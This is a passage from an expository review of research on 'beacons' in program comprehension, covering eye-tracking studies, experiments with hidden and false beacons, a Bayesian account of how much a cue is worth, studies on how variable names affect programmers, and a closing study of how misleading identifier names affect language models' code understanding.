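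The second kind fits the term "beacon" only loosely, because most programmers would write the test on line 6 differently. Readers who had never seen it written this way could not have recognized it as a sign of anything, and may have looked at it for a long time because it was hard to understand.

Time spent looking at a line is therefore an ambiguous sign of a beacon. If a beacon works as Brooks described, an expert should need only a glance at it, so the best beacons might attract the shortest looks. Researchers who treat long looks as the mark of a beacon will tend to pick out difficult lines, as well as comments, which received more attention than anything else in this experiment.

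Readers had other reasons to linger. The mistake in the code they saw reversed the two comparison signs, so the search moved away from its target. Crosby and Stelovsky planned to study how the error affected those who noticed it, but their main results don't separate those people from the rest. Everybody had also taken a quiz on binary search beforehand, and the code ended with the comment `BinSearch`, so nobody had to work out what kind of program it was. The experiment can show how people study a program they have already identified, but not which line they would have used to identify it.

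However, difficulty alone does not explain the result. Line 6 was at least as hard for the students, whose course had covered this version of the search two months earlier, yet they spent a smaller share of their time on it. The experienced readers seem to have known that this line was the most important one to get right. Judging where the important information is takes skill, though not the same skill as recognition.

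A short look at a line is also ambiguous, because an eye tracker can record that a programmer looked at the line but not what they understood. *When you ignore what you see* (2020), a case study of an experienced programmer, is about "proof-readers' errors", in which experts process the code they predicted instead of the code on the page. A programmer who makes this error on line 3 may look straight at a reversed comparison and read it as the correct one.

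### Looking for beacons in Java

Noone and Mooney (2019), in *Beacons and Novice Programming Comprehension*, searched for beacons in code smaller than a whole sorting program, such as a single loop. They showed ten short Java programs to 24 experienced undergraduates, who had to choose each program's output from a list while an inexpensive eye tracker recorded their gaze.

The researchers marked an area as a potential beacon if most of the people who answered correctly spent a large share of their time on it, or if people went straight to it and then solved the problem quickly. They found three candidates: groups of `if` conditions, the limits of nested loops, and the line in a loop that does the calculation, such as `result += array[i]`, which adds the next number to a running total.

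The task alone could explain why people looked at these places. To work out a loop's output, a reader has to know where it starts, where it stops and what it adds up. Someone who traced the program one step at a time, with no idea of its purpose, would look at the same places. The rule for marking beacons is also loose, since both a long study and a quick glance can qualify. And because the experiment had no novices, it can't show whether experience affects where people look.

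Noone and Mooney treat the results as a first phase and have a better plan for the second, based on an experiment with a medical puzzle. People had to work out how to destroy a tumour with lasers without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to fire several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Noone and Mooney report that about a third of people solved the puzzle unaided. Successful solvers had looked at the skin in the diagram, and when the skin pulsed very slightly, 67 percent of people solved it. When a different part pulsed, people did no better than usual.

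The same design would suit code. One group would see the suspected beacons flash, another would see other lines flash, and a third would see no flashing. If only the first group improved, that would be strong evidence that the beacons were not just places where people happened to look.

### Students, experts and larger programs

The experienced readers in these eye-tracking studies were mostly students. Eight of the nine in the binary search experiment were in graduate school, and the Java experiment used undergraduates. They knew more than beginners, but few people would expect them to find their way around an unfamiliar payroll system. According to the *Appendix*, Schmidt measured experience by the number of computer science courses a person had taken.

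Years of programming may also be the wrong measure of expertise. In experiments that the *Appendix* attributes to Davies (1990), the programmers had similar amounts of programming experience, but only some had experience of program design. Those who did recalled more of the standard solutions to common programming problems. If recognizing such patterns depends on training in design, then a difference between "novices" and "experts" has at least two possible causes, programming experience and design training.

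The programs are an even greater limitation. Sorting and searching are standard course material, and the students in the binary search experiment had recently completed a laboratory session on that algorithm. The whole program also fits on one screen. In a large system, a programmer has to find the right file before any line in it can serve as a beacon, and none of these experiments tested how programmers do that.

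In *GazePrinter*, Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) used a larger program and more experienced experts. They asked researchers who had worked as software engineers to read a library management system of about 2,200 lines, and recorded their eye movements. They then put usable recordings from three of these researchers into a tool that showed newcomers where the experts had looked. The tool ranked the ten files the experts had looked at most and put coloured bars beside the code, darker where the experts had looked more.

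The experiment involved 40 novices, and the analysis covered 19 with the tool and 19 without. They spent around nine minutes reading the system and then tried to make two small changes, one of which was to lighten the colour of a button. Those with the tool went through the files in an order significantly closer to the experts', with an average distance of 45 on the researchers' measure, compared with 63 for the others.

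The newcomers with the tool did not differ significantly from those without it in how long they took, how well they did or how much mental effort they reported. The average score was 0.20 with the tool and 0.24 without it, where a full point meant a correct change. With scores that low, the tasks may have been too hard to reveal a modest benefit. The newcomers with the tool rated their own understanding higher, at 5.1 out of 10 against 3.9, but this difference was not significant either.

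The figures for individual lines matter more for beacons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lines looked at by the group with the tool had an overlap of 0.26 with the experts' lines, compared with 0.33 for the group without it. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to the group without the tool having covered nearly the whole system, which meant it was bound to hit more of the experts' lines. Even so, the tool's clearest effect was on which files the newcomers chose, and it is much less clear that they noticed what the experts had noticed within those files.

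One participant complained that the tool didn't explain why the highlighted parts were important. That may be the main problem with showing newcomers where an expert looked. A bar beside a line can't show whether the expert recognized something there or got stuck, and a newcomer who doesn't know what a swap is for will learn little from being shown one. The experiment also had no group that saw misleading highlights, so it can't separate the value of the experts' choices from the effect of having fewer files to read.

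Another option is to teach people what the beacons mean. In *Evaluating Beacons, the Role of Variables, Tracing, and Abstract Tracing*, Hassan, Cunningham and Zilles (2023) considered beacons among several techniques that might help novices explain what a piece of code is for. They expect students to need a collection of techniques and some knowledge of when to use each. For now, they recommend teaching from the bottom up, starting with what the code does in concrete cases and then moving to its purpose.

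## What happens when a beacon is hidden or false

After her recall study, Susan Wiedenbeck changed the code itself in experiments to see whether people understood it less well. Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1989) published a two-page article on the subject, *Beacons an initial program comprehension*, in the *SIGCHI Bulletin*, a newsletter on human-computer interaction. *The Initial Stage of Program Comprehension* (Wiedenbeck, 1991) then reported four studies that each altered programs in a different way.

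### Four ways to change a program

All four studies compared novices with advanced programmers. In the first three, according to the *Extended Online Appendix*, participants studied a program, described what it did, rated their confidence in their understanding, and wrote the program down from memory. The description matters most, because someone may recall every line of a program and still be wrong about its purpose. The confidence rating shows whether participants who described the program incorrectly doubted their understanding.

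In the first study, some programs contained a beacon and others disguised it. When a beacon is disguised, the computer still carries out the operation, but the reader doesn't see it in its familiar form. In the bubble sort, for example, one could replace the three lines of the swap with these:

```
a[j] = a[j] + a[j + 1]
a[j + 1] = a[j] - a[j + 1]
a[j] = a[j] - a[j + 1]
```

If the two numbers are 3 and 1, the first line changes them to 4 and 1, the second to 4 and 3, and the third to 1 and 3. The three lines swap the numbers, so the function still sorts a list of whole numbers, but a reader has to do the arithmetic to find that out.

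The second study compared prototypical programs, written the way most programmers would write them, with unusual ones. This changes more than hiding one feature does, so a difference in understanding is harder to trace to a particular beacon.

In the third study, some of the programs contained a false beacon. The following function would make a good one:

```
def g(a):
    n = len(a)
    for i in range(n):
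        for j in range(i):
            t = a[i][j]
            a[i][j] = a[j][i]
            a[j][i] = t
    return a
```

Here `a` is a square grid of numbers, and `a[i][j]` is the number in row `i` and column `j`. The function turns the rows into columns, so a grid with the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 becomes one with the rows 1, 3 and 2, 4. It has two nested loops and a swap, like the bubble sort, but it never compares the numbers, so it can't be sorting them.

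For the last study, Wiedenbeck prepared four versions of one program, a correct one and three with lines missing. Participants described the program's function and, if they thought the program was incorrect, explained why. This design can separate two ways of identifying the program. People who run it in their heads should notice the missing lines, while people who recognize it from a beacon may correctly call it a sort without noticing that it would not work as written.

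The *Appendix* summarizes the four studies together. Programmers used beacons when they first tried to understand a program, and beacons reduced how deeply they had to study it and how much of it they had to simulate. Advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did and used them better. False beacons tended to mislead people about the program's function. The summary gives no percentages and does not separate the false-beacon results for novices and advanced programmers. We can infer from advanced programmers' greater reliance on beacons that false ones would probably fool them more often.

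These results support Brooks's theory much more strongly than good recall of the swap does. An expert could remember a swap because they had already worked out that the program sorts, but that can't explain why adding a swap to a program that doesn't sort makes people misjudge what the program does. The evidence is still thin for such a basic claim. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a systematic review, cites only two studies to show that indicators, its general term for beacons and similar cues, produce a false understanding when they are misleading.

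When a beacon is hidden, the reader usually knows that they don't yet understand the program and can start tracing it. Détienne's 1990 chapter *Expert Programming Knowledge* describes experts who, while debugging, mentally simulated a piece of code when it had no name, familiar structure or documentation to indicate its goal. Simulation takes time but can lead to the right answer. A reader who finds a false beacon, however, thinks they already have the answer and has less reason to keep reading.

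### Why unusual code costs experts more

Détienne also describes an experiment by Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) that resembles Wiedenbeck's second study. They removed one line from a program and asked people to supply the line that best completed it, without telling them what the program was for. Some of the programs followed the usual conventions and others broke them. A program that averages numbers can show what breaking them involves:

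```
total = -99999
count = ____
num = 0
while num != 99999:
    num = int(input())
    total = total + num
    count = count + 1
print(total / count)
```

The user types numbers one at a time and enters 99999 to stop. The loop adds the 99999 to the total and counts it as an entry before it ends. The total starts at -99999 to cancel the first effect, and `count` has to start at -1 to cancel the second. A programmer who has written many counters will want to start `count` at 0. With that start, if the user typed 4, 6 and 99999, the program would divide 10 by 3 instead of 2.

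Experts did better than novices overall, and both groups did better on the conventional programs, but the unconventional ones lowered the experts' scores more. That alone might mean only that the novices' scores were already low and had less room to drop. The experts' mistakes are more informative, because they tended to fill the gap with the conventional line even where the rest of the program required a different one, as we'd expect if they were completing a familiar pattern without working through the code. The task encourages this, though, since someone asked for the line that "best" completes a strange program may reasonably suspect that the strange part is the mistake.

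### How much a beacon is worth

Whether it is reasonable to trust a beacon depends on how often it appears in programs that don't do what it suggests. The standard way to combine this with what the reader already believes is a form of Bayes' rule:

```
posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

                   share of programs that fit the hypothesis and have the cue
likelihood ratio = ----------------------------------------------------------
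                   share of programs that don't fit it but have the cue
```

The likelihood ratio is the measure of strength used earlier for a call to `sort`. Each share is a proportion within its own group. The prior odds are the odds the reader assigns before seeing the cue.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the prior odds that a program sorts are 1 to 4. Out of 100 such programs, 20 sort and 80 do something else. Suppose also that a swap appears in 80 percent of the sorts and 10 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, which is 8, and the posterior odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. If 60 percent of the other programs also contain a swap, the ratio drops to 80 divided by 60, or 4/3, and the posterior odds are only 1 to 3. Counting the programs gives the same answers:

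| Invented case | Sorts with a swap | Other programs with a swap | Odds that it sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of other programs swap | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2 to 1 |
| 60% of other programs swap | 16 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 1 to 3 |

The swap is equally common in sorts in both cases, but in the second case it raises the probability that the program is a sort only from 20 percent to 25 percent. A reader who knows only that sorts usually have swaps therefore can't tell how much evidence a swap provides. It is easy to judge a swap by that fact alone, because textbooks and courses teach what sorts look like, not how often other programs look the same.

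Even in the first case, eight of the 24 programs with a swap don't sort, so a reader who concludes "sort" every time will be wrong about a third of the time. Ordinary programs that reverse a list or turn rows into columns also contain swaps, so this mistake can happen even when nobody has planted a false beacon. The swap is good evidence of sorting, but the reader is wrong to treat odds of 2 to 1 as certainty.

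The same arithmetic shows why hiding a beacon does harm. In the first case, four sorts and 72 other programs have no visible swap, so a reader who looks for one and doesn't find it should lower their estimate of the chance that the program is a sort from one in five to one in 19. If the program is in fact a sort with a disguised swap, this correct reasoning makes their estimate less accurate. A beginner who doesn't associate swaps with sorting would not have changed their estimate. In the second case, where the swap is a weak sign, its absence lowers the estimate only to one in nine.

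This could explain why advanced programmers both gained more from Wiedenbeck's beacons and relied on them more. For a reader who has never connected swaps with sorting, a swap has a likelihood ratio of 1, so seeing one doesn't change their guess about what the code does, whether the beacon is real or false. Experience can also lower a ratio that a beginner had set too high, as when Crosby and colleagues' advanced programmers gave lower ratings to lines they knew from other programs. If this explanation is right, false beacons should fool experts mainly when the feature is a reliable sign in ordinary code, while half-trained readers should be fooled by a wider range of features. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

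The formula is a standard for judging readers' conclusions, not a description of how they think. It also gives a reason to be cautious about the experiments. Wiedenbeck's participants had learned what swaps mean from ordinary programs, then read programs that had been altered to mislead them. The error rate in such a study will overstate how often beacons mislead people in daily work. But a programmer who opens a file because something in it is broken isn't reading ordinary code either, since faulty programs are more likely than others to contain something that isn't what it looks like.

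### Small programs that break expectations

Wiedenbeck's beacons indicate what a whole program does, but readers also take much smaller features as signs, including the layout of the page. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people to predict exactly what ten short Python programs would print. The programs had two or three versions each, and participants saw one version of each program, chosen at random. The participants averaged two years of Python experience, although 94 had a year or less.

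One of the programs was roughly this:

```
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print("The count is", i)

    print("Done counting")
```

The last line is indented, so it belongs to the loop and the computer prints "Done counting" four times. Python ignores the two blank lines. In this version, 59 percent of the answers treated the last line as if it came after the loop, compared with 15 percent when the blank lines were missing. The message contributes to the error, since people normally announce that they are done once. But the message was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the blank lines. Programmers use blank lines to separate blocks of code, so a blank line is a fairly good sign that a block has ended, although here it was a false one.

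More experienced participants were not significantly less likely to make this mistake. Experience did help on other programs, including one that defined three functions in one order and used them in another. The mismatch slowed somebody with no Python experience by an estimated 21 seconds, and each year of Python experience reduced that delay by about seven seconds, so it would disappear after about three years. Hansen and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers have learned not to expect the two orders to match, because real programs often define functions out of order.

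One program selected some numbers from each of two lists and printed both selections. It then printed the numbers that the two original lists had in common. In 22 percent of the answers, people instead gave the numbers that the two selections had in common, and those with more Python experience were more likely to make this error. One participant explained afterwards that using the selections had seemed the logical next step. In most programs it would be, since there is little point in computing something and then not using it.

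A similar expectation may explain why another of the programs caught so many people. This is a shortened version:

```
def twice(num):
    num = num * 2

added = 4
twice(added)
print(added)
```

The function doubles its own copy of the number and discards the result, so the program prints 4. The original applied four such functions in a row, two that added 1 and two that doubled, and about half of the participants got the answer wrong. The typical wrong answer was 22, which would be correct if the functions worked as their names suggest. Python experience reduced the error here.

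The results are mixed. Hansen and colleagues expected experienced programmers to make more errors when a program that looked like a standard sum and product started from the wrong values, but they found no such effect. People scored lower on the conventional version, probably because they had to multiply 1, 2, 3 and 4, while one of the "bad" versions multiplied everything by zero.

Most participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned 75 cents for a session of up to 45 minutes. Some were surely careless, but carelessness would affect both versions of a program about equally, so it can't explain a gap as wide as 59 versus 15 percent. The findings about experience are less reliable, because the study tested for them on many programs and a few will look significant by chance. The task also differs from Wiedenbeck's in that people have to trace the code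 to predict its output. Even so, many of them based their answers on what the code looked like.

### When the evidence is in another part of the program

Hansen and colleagues' participants had everything they needed on one screen. In a larger program, the line that would correct a wrong guess may be in a routine that the reader has no reason to open. Letovsky and Soloway studied this problem in 1986. They used the word "plan" for a standard technique for achieving a goal in code. A plan is delocalized when its lines are scattered over the program.

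In the study, six professional programmers were videotaped as they modified a program of about 300 lines in Fortran, an older language for scientific computing. Four of them were experts with between three and 20 years of experience. The program managed a small database of names, addresses and phone numbers, and the programmers had to add a way for users to restore a record they had deleted earlier in the same session. As they worked, the programmers said aloud which piece of code or documentation they were looking at and why. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

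One of them wrote the new restoring routine by copying the existing deleting routine and adapting it. The copy contained this line:

```
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

He didn't know what `NCHNGE` was for, so he looked it up in the documentation and read that it held the number of changes made to the database during the session. He wondered aloud whether restoring a record counted as a change, decided that it probably did, and left the line as it was.

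The reason for counting changes was in the main part of the program, which he wasn't looking at. At the end of a session, the program saved the database only if the count was not zero. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so the new routine should have *subtracted* 1. With his version, the program would save an unchanged database if a user deleted a record and immediately restored it.

The deleting routine also contained a more obscure line:

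```
IREC = 0
```

According to the documentation, `IREC` held the position of the current record, or 0 if there was none. An experienced programmer immediately concluded that the line was there to note that the deleted record no longer existed. This was a sensible explanation, but the line had a different purpose. Another routine saved time by reusing the last record if the user asked for the same name twice in a row, and the line stopped it from reusing a record that had just been deleted. Because the programmer misunderstood this, his program searched the whole database unnecessarily whenever somebody restored a record straight after deleting it.

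Four of the six participants reacted visibly to that line, for example by scratching their heads. Only one is described as following the value forward through the program until he found out what the line achieved. The documentation, which some participants thought was better than average, explained what `IREC` contained but not why anyone would set it to 0 at that point.

The programmers also failed to notice a redundant check, as did the program's author. The database could hold only a fixed number of records, and the program checked this limit both when it created a record and when it read the saved file. The first check kept the file from ever containing too many records, so the second was unnecessary. Letovsky and Soloway think readers assume that every piece of code does something essential. Maintainers who make this assumption add new code but seldom remove any, and the program becomes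 harder to understand with each change.

This evidence differs in kind from Wiedenbeck's. Letovsky and Soloway studied only six people and didn't give any of them a version of the program with the scattered lines brought together. Their study therefore shows in detail how a local clue can lead a competent person to a false conclusion, but not how much more often this happens when a plan is scattered. The mistakes were also minor. Both modified programs did some unnecessary work, but neither of these two errors lost or corrupted a record.

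### In defence of relying on beacons

Part of the explanation may be that some mistakes do little harm. Letovsky and Soloway believe that programmers are most likely to accept an unverified assumption when it is very plausible, checking it looks laborious, and little seems to depend on it. Accepting an assumption makes sense under these conditions, because checking is worthwhile only when the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the effort of checking.

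If the odds are 2 to 1 that the program with the swap sorts, a reader who assumes it does has a one in three chance of being wrong. If a mistake would waste an hour and a check takes five minutes, skipping the check wastes 20 minutes on average, so the reader should check. They might look for a comparison between the two elements that the swap exchanges. If, again with invented figures, 90 percent of sorts with a swap and 10 percent of other programs with a swap have such a comparison, finding it multiplies the odds by 9, to 18 to 1. The chance of a mistake is now one in 19, and skipping another five-minute check wastes only about three minutes on average. It is then reasonable for the reader to stop, even though they will occasionally be wrong.

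If they find no comparison, as in the function `g`, the odds that the code is a sort drop to 2 to 9. This single check makes a probable sort improbable. Features that often occur together add less evidence. For example, two nested loops would do little to strengthen the case for a sort if most programs that contain a swap also have them.

Letovsky and Soloway discuss forbidding assumptions altogether, which some advocates of structured programming came close to recommending. In the strictest form, programmers write a proof of correctness along with the code, and maintainers read the proof. Letovsky and Soloway object that this would make reading slow and tedious, and that people are unreliable at formal deduction even when they try hard. A proof also wouldn't help explain `IREC = 0`, because it could establish that the value is now zero, which the reader can already see, but not why the programmer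 wanted it to be zero.

They propose making checks easier instead. The documentation for `NCHNGE` should have said that its purpose was to decide whether to save the database, and a short comment beside `IREC = 0` should have mentioned the search routine. Either note would have put the distant evidence where the reader needed it.

Following conventions helps readers because the more consistently programmers use a feature for one purpose, the higher its likelihood ratio as evidence of that purpose, and the more time readers save by trusting it. The experts in Soloway and Ehrlich's experiment had learned habits that work in most of the code they would encounter, so it would be odd to fault them for relying on those habits in programs that deliberately broke the rules.

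People are more easily misled when they don't notice that they have skipped checking the code. Détienne found that experts debugging someone else's program had trouble detecting an error where they strongly expected the correct value, and didn't check whether it was there. Détienne thinks this is even more likely when people read their own programs, since they have firm ideas about what they wrote. Expectations also affected what people remembered. One expert recalled a loop as beginning with `while`, the usual choice for that kind of loop, when the program had used `repeat`. Another recalled a separate routine for creating records, which programs of that type normally have but this one didn't.

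A rule about when checking is worthwhile would not help such readers, because they don't realize they are guessing. Knowing which kinds of code to suspect may help them more. In an experiment by Détienne and Soloway, experts ran programs in their heads with actual numbers to check for unforeseen interactions between parts, typically when the program computed an average. Détienne suggests they had learned from experience that counters in loops often cause trouble, as the count in the averaging program above would.

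A check is also useless if the code would pass it even when the hypothesis is wrong. If someone who believes that a function sorts tries it on the list 1, 2, 3, it will return 1, 2, 3 whether it sorts the list or leaves it unchanged. The input 3, 1, 2 is a better test because a sort returns 1, 2, 3, a function that leaves the list unchanged returns 3, 1, 2, and one that reverses the list returns 2, 1, 3.

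Hassan and colleagues interviewed students from an introductory Python course, asking them to explain the purpose of short pieces of code with uninformative names. The students received help only if they got stuck. To direct them to a beacon, the interviewer asked them to identify the most important line, but this rarely helped because they didn't connect that line with the others. Tracing the code with actual values helped students who had mistaken it for a familiar pattern, provided the values could expose the mistake. Students could usually find such values themselves when the interviewer asked for an input that might contradict what they believed.

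## Names and comments as beacons, for people and for language models

Suppose a programmer renames the bubble sort from `f` to `reverse_list` everywhere in the program. The program runs exactly as before, but the new name gives readers a strong, misleading reason to think the function reverses lists.

Unlike the swap in Wiedenbeck's experiments, a name doesn't affect what the program does. A swap is part of the running code, so even when it is a false beacon for sorting, the program does swap something. A name is only its author's description of the code, and it may be wrong because the author was careless or because somebody later changed the code without changing the name. Comments have the same weakness. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a name's value as evidence depends on how reliably programmers name things, while a swap's depends on what programs with swaps usually do.

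Readers can hardly avoid names. In large open-source projects, identifiers make up about a third of the tokens (the separate words and symbols of the code) and about two thirds of the characters, according to figures cited in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017).

Names are also convenient for experiments because renaming doesn't change the program's operations, so any difference in understanding has to come from the names. Disguising a swap, by contrast, makes the code itself harder to follow, so a reader might struggle for reasons unrelated to the missing beacon.

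### How much good names help

Gellenbeck and Cook (1991) varied the names of variables and procedures. According to Avidan and Feitelson, meaningful names of both kinds served as beacons to what a program does at a high level. This extended the evidence for beacons beyond code patterns such as swapping two values.

Teasley (1994) looked at which kinds of knowledge about a program depend on names. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, people studied programs with either meaningful or nonsense variable names, then answered questions about single operations, control flow, the state of the program and its overall function. With nonsense names, novices learned less about the overall function but just as much about the lower-level details. This makes sense because a reader can see that a line adds two numbers whatever their names, but the purpose of adding them may be clear only from the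 names. The naming made no difference for experienced programmers.

A larger experiment found nearly the opposite pattern. Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, asked 88 Java developers to find faults in four programs of 27 lines each. One program converted names like `text_in_notation` to the form `textInNotation`. The version with short names had variables called `parts` and `result` and a function called `lowercase`. In the descriptive version, these became `singleWordParts`, `convertedInput` and `lowercaseFirstLetter`. The fault was that the program lowercased the first letter of each later word instead of capitalizing it.

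Participants could see only seven lines at a time and moved this window up and down with the arrow keys. With descriptive names, they found faults of this kind about 30 seconds, or 14 percent, faster. They also changed reading direction less often, perhaps because they had less need to go back and check what a variable was for. Each person also looked for two syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which people can find without understanding the program. The names had no significant effect on this task, which rules out the possibility that the longer names simply made the text easier to look at.

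The effect was small, with names explaining about 2 percent of the variation, and the difference in times only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Schankin and colleagues also excluded people who needed more than ten minutes or more than three attempts to find a fault. That is reasonable in an online study, where some participants will have taken breaks, but it may have removed the people who had the most trouble with the short names.

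The more experienced half of the participants took 208 seconds on average with short names and 160 with descriptive ones. The less experienced half took 238 and 226 seconds, a difference that was not significant. Descriptive names clearly helped the experienced readers here, whereas in Teasley's experiment only the novices depended on names.

The two experiments may be less contradictory than they look, but it is too early to say who needs good names most. Teasley compared meaningful names with nonsense and tested what people knew afterwards, whereas Schankin and colleagues compared decent names with better ones and measured time. An experienced programmer might reach the same understanding with nonsense names but take longer, and a test of knowledge would miss the delay. The groups also differ, since the "novices" in the Java study had been programming for up to six years. Schankin and colleagues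 suggest that descriptive names help people who already know more, but note that their analysis can't establish that the two halves of their sample really differ. They also cite an experiment by Lawrie and colleagues in which work experience affected people's confidence in their answers but not their comprehension.

### When a real name misleads

The researchers in the Java study wrote the programs themselves and chose names they thought were good, whereas Avidan and Feitelson used names that working programmers had chosen. They took six methods (Java's term for functions) from widely used open-source libraries and asked nine professional developers to explain what each method did.

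The researchers replaced every method's name with `xxx`, so that only the variable names could help. For each method, some participants saw all the original variable names from the start, while the others first saw single letters in their place. After these participants gave an answer, or after ten minutes, the experimenter revealed some of the real names, and later the rest. About half of the reveals began with the parameters, which name a method's inputs, and the others with the local variables, which hold intermediate results. In the bubble sort, `a` is a parameter and `n`, `i`, `j` and `t` are local variables.

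The table shows how many minutes people took to reach an answer.

| Method | Original names from the start | Single letters first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5 to 8 | 7 to 19 |
| `indexOfAny` | 2 to 7 | 12.5 to 22 |
| `substringsBetween` | 6 to 15 | 15 to 18 |
| `repeat` | 3.5 to 6.5 | 5 to 11 |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5 to 10, with half of the answers wrong | 8 to 12, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | one person gave up and one was wrong | about as long, all correct |

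The original names saved a great deal of time on the first three methods, and the differences were statistically significant despite the tiny groups. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because people who started with single-letter names would have taken even longer if the experimenter had never revealed the real ones.

The `reverse` method shows how a name can direct attention to a detail of the code. It reverses the part of a list between two positions, excluding the item at the end position. The only sign of this exclusion in the code is a `- 1` on one line. All the participants who started with single-letter names missed its significance until they saw that one parameter was called `endIndexExclusive`. One of them said he had seen the `- 1` from the start but had not treated it correctly.

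The original names in `replaceChars` had the opposite effect. The method takes a text and two parameters, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Given the text "hello", the search characters "hl" and the replacements "jp", it changes every h to j and every l to p, which produces "jeppo". An ordinary search-and-replace would look for "hl" as a unit and return "hello" unchanged. Three of the four developers who saw the original names thought at first that the method did an ordinary search-and-replace and that they only needed to verify this. One of them changed his mind after studying the code, but the other two never did.

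Everybody who began with single letters got `replaceChars` right, but by then they had also seen some of the original names, so the result doesn't show that having no name is better than having a misleading one. Unlike the other readers, they had worked on the code before seeing those names. This suggests that a misleading name does the most damage when it gives a reader their first hypothesis, as Brooks's model would predict, and less once the reader has a rough idea of what the code does. One side of the comparison had only four people, so this explanation is tentative.

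The names in `abbreviateMiddle` were poor. The variable `targetSting`, evidently a misspelling of "target string", held a number. Another variable was called `length`, and participants asked what it was the length of.

The developers considered parameters more helpful than local variables in 79 percent of cases. In `reverse` and `indexOfAny`, nobody who started with single letters reached the right answer before seeing the parameters, even if they had already seen the names of the local variables. One explanation is that programmers choose parameter names more carefully because other people use them. A reader can also often see how the code computes a local variable, but has no such help with an input. The question may also have favoured parameters, since anyone explaining what a method does is likely to start with its inputs. Parameter and local variable names sometimes overlap, as in `substringsBetween`,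 where the parameters `open` and `close` had matching local variables `openLen` and `closeLen`, and either pair was enough.

Avidan and Feitelson had not been looking for bad names and did not realize how bad some were until the experiment was under way. Yet names in half of the six methods were confusing or worse. This sample is far too small to estimate how common the problem is, and readers normally also have the method's name and comments to help them. But the methods came from popular libraries, where one would expect better-than-average naming.

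### Why programmers disagree about names

A name chosen in good faith can also mislead if the reader would have meant something else by it. Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, tested whether programmers agree on names. They reproduced an earlier study that described programming problems and asked people to name the variables a solution would need. The wording of a description could influence the names people chose, so the earlier study gave the descriptions in Hebrew to bilingual participants, who chose names in English.

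The reproduction replaced most of the description with real code whose variables had single-letter names. In one experiment, 71 people renamed the variables in a program that scored entries to a dairy company's quiz and picked the winners. A separate experiment used short functions from public libraries. The main results held despite the change of method. People chose very different names for the same variable, and two developers were unlikely to choose the same one. Experienced developers used slightly longer names than inexperienced students.

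Alpern and colleagues also examined where the disagreement came from. Some concepts appear in nearly everybody's name for a variable. Others are alternatives, where people see the same thing differently, and some are optional, so one person includes them and another leaves them out. The word "exclusive" in `endIndexExclusive` would probably count as optional, but it was the part of the name that the readers of `reverse` needed.

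The earlier study also proposed that people build a name by choosing which concepts to include, picking a word for each, and deciding how to put the words together. The reproduction confirmed that people who learn about these steps produce names that independent judges consider better. Telling participants only that longer names are better did not have this effect. This result is relevant to the Java study, where the descriptive names were also longer.

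These results concern how people write names, so they don't confirm any of the findings about how names affect readers. No comparable reproduction exists for the experiments by Teasley or by Avidan and Feitelson. Several studies with different methods support the finding that good names help readers, so it seems reliable. The findings about experience and about parameters are much less certain.

### Four sets of names for the same program

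Large language models learn to predict text, including a great deal of code. In that code, a function called `average` nearly always computes an average, so a model that relies on the name will usually be right. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models rely on names too much, a tendency they call lexical overemphasis or, less formally, "lexical superstition".

Their method gives each program four sets of names. An invented example shows how it works:

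```
def average(numbers):              # original
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)

def mean(values):                  # similar
    amount = sum(values)
    return amount / len(values)

def func0(var0):                   # anonymous
    var1 = sum(var0)
    return var1 / len(var0)

def count_vowels(letters):         # misleading
    vowels = sum(letters)
    return vowels / len(letters)
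```

All four functions compute an average. The similar names are close in meaning to the originals, and the anonymous ones are placeholders. For the misleading version, the researchers take names from another randomly chosen program and match them by type and order of appearance. They check that only the names have changed, and they leave out cases where a name can affect what a program does, such as when the program looks up one of its own parts by name while running.

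Shen and colleagues tested models on four tasks. In the matching task, the model sees a program and a short description and has to decide whether they belong together. Half of the descriptions are wrong, so guessing would score 50 percent. Here are the results for three of the four models:

| Names | LLaMA3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 91% | 88% |
| Similar | 92% | 87% | 85% |
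| Anonymous | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| Misleading | 71% | 73% | 68% |

Most of the additional errors were rejections of correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77 percent of the correct descriptions when the program had its original names and only 39 percent when the names were misleading.

In the search task, a model gets a description and ranks programs by how well they fit it. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right program, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as a quarter. Misleading names reduced the average for CodeBERT, a small and fairly old model, from 0.93 to 0.37. They also gave the lowest scores on the remaining tasks, which were summarizing a program in one sentence and completing a program from its first few lines.

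Misleading names might lower a model's score only because they are unusual. To test whether their false meaning matters, the researchers gave the models each program with two descriptions, one of the program itself and one of the program that had supplied the misleading names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99 percent of the time with the original names, 99 percent with anonymous names, and 76 percent with misleading names. This is the study's clearest evidence that false names act as false beacons, because the score with anonymous names shows that the model could identify the programs from the code alone. The result also fits a 2024 study listed in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), in which random and misleading names both made models worse at finding and matching code, and misleading names often had the larger effect.

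The completion task is harder to interpret. In one example, the original program computed how far numbers lie from their average. After Shen and colleagues renamed the function `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo finished it with code that counted even and odd numbers. They count this as a failure because the existing lines computed an average. But the function was unfinished and its name was good evidence of what its author wanted, so a human programmer might well have decided that the existing lines were wrong.

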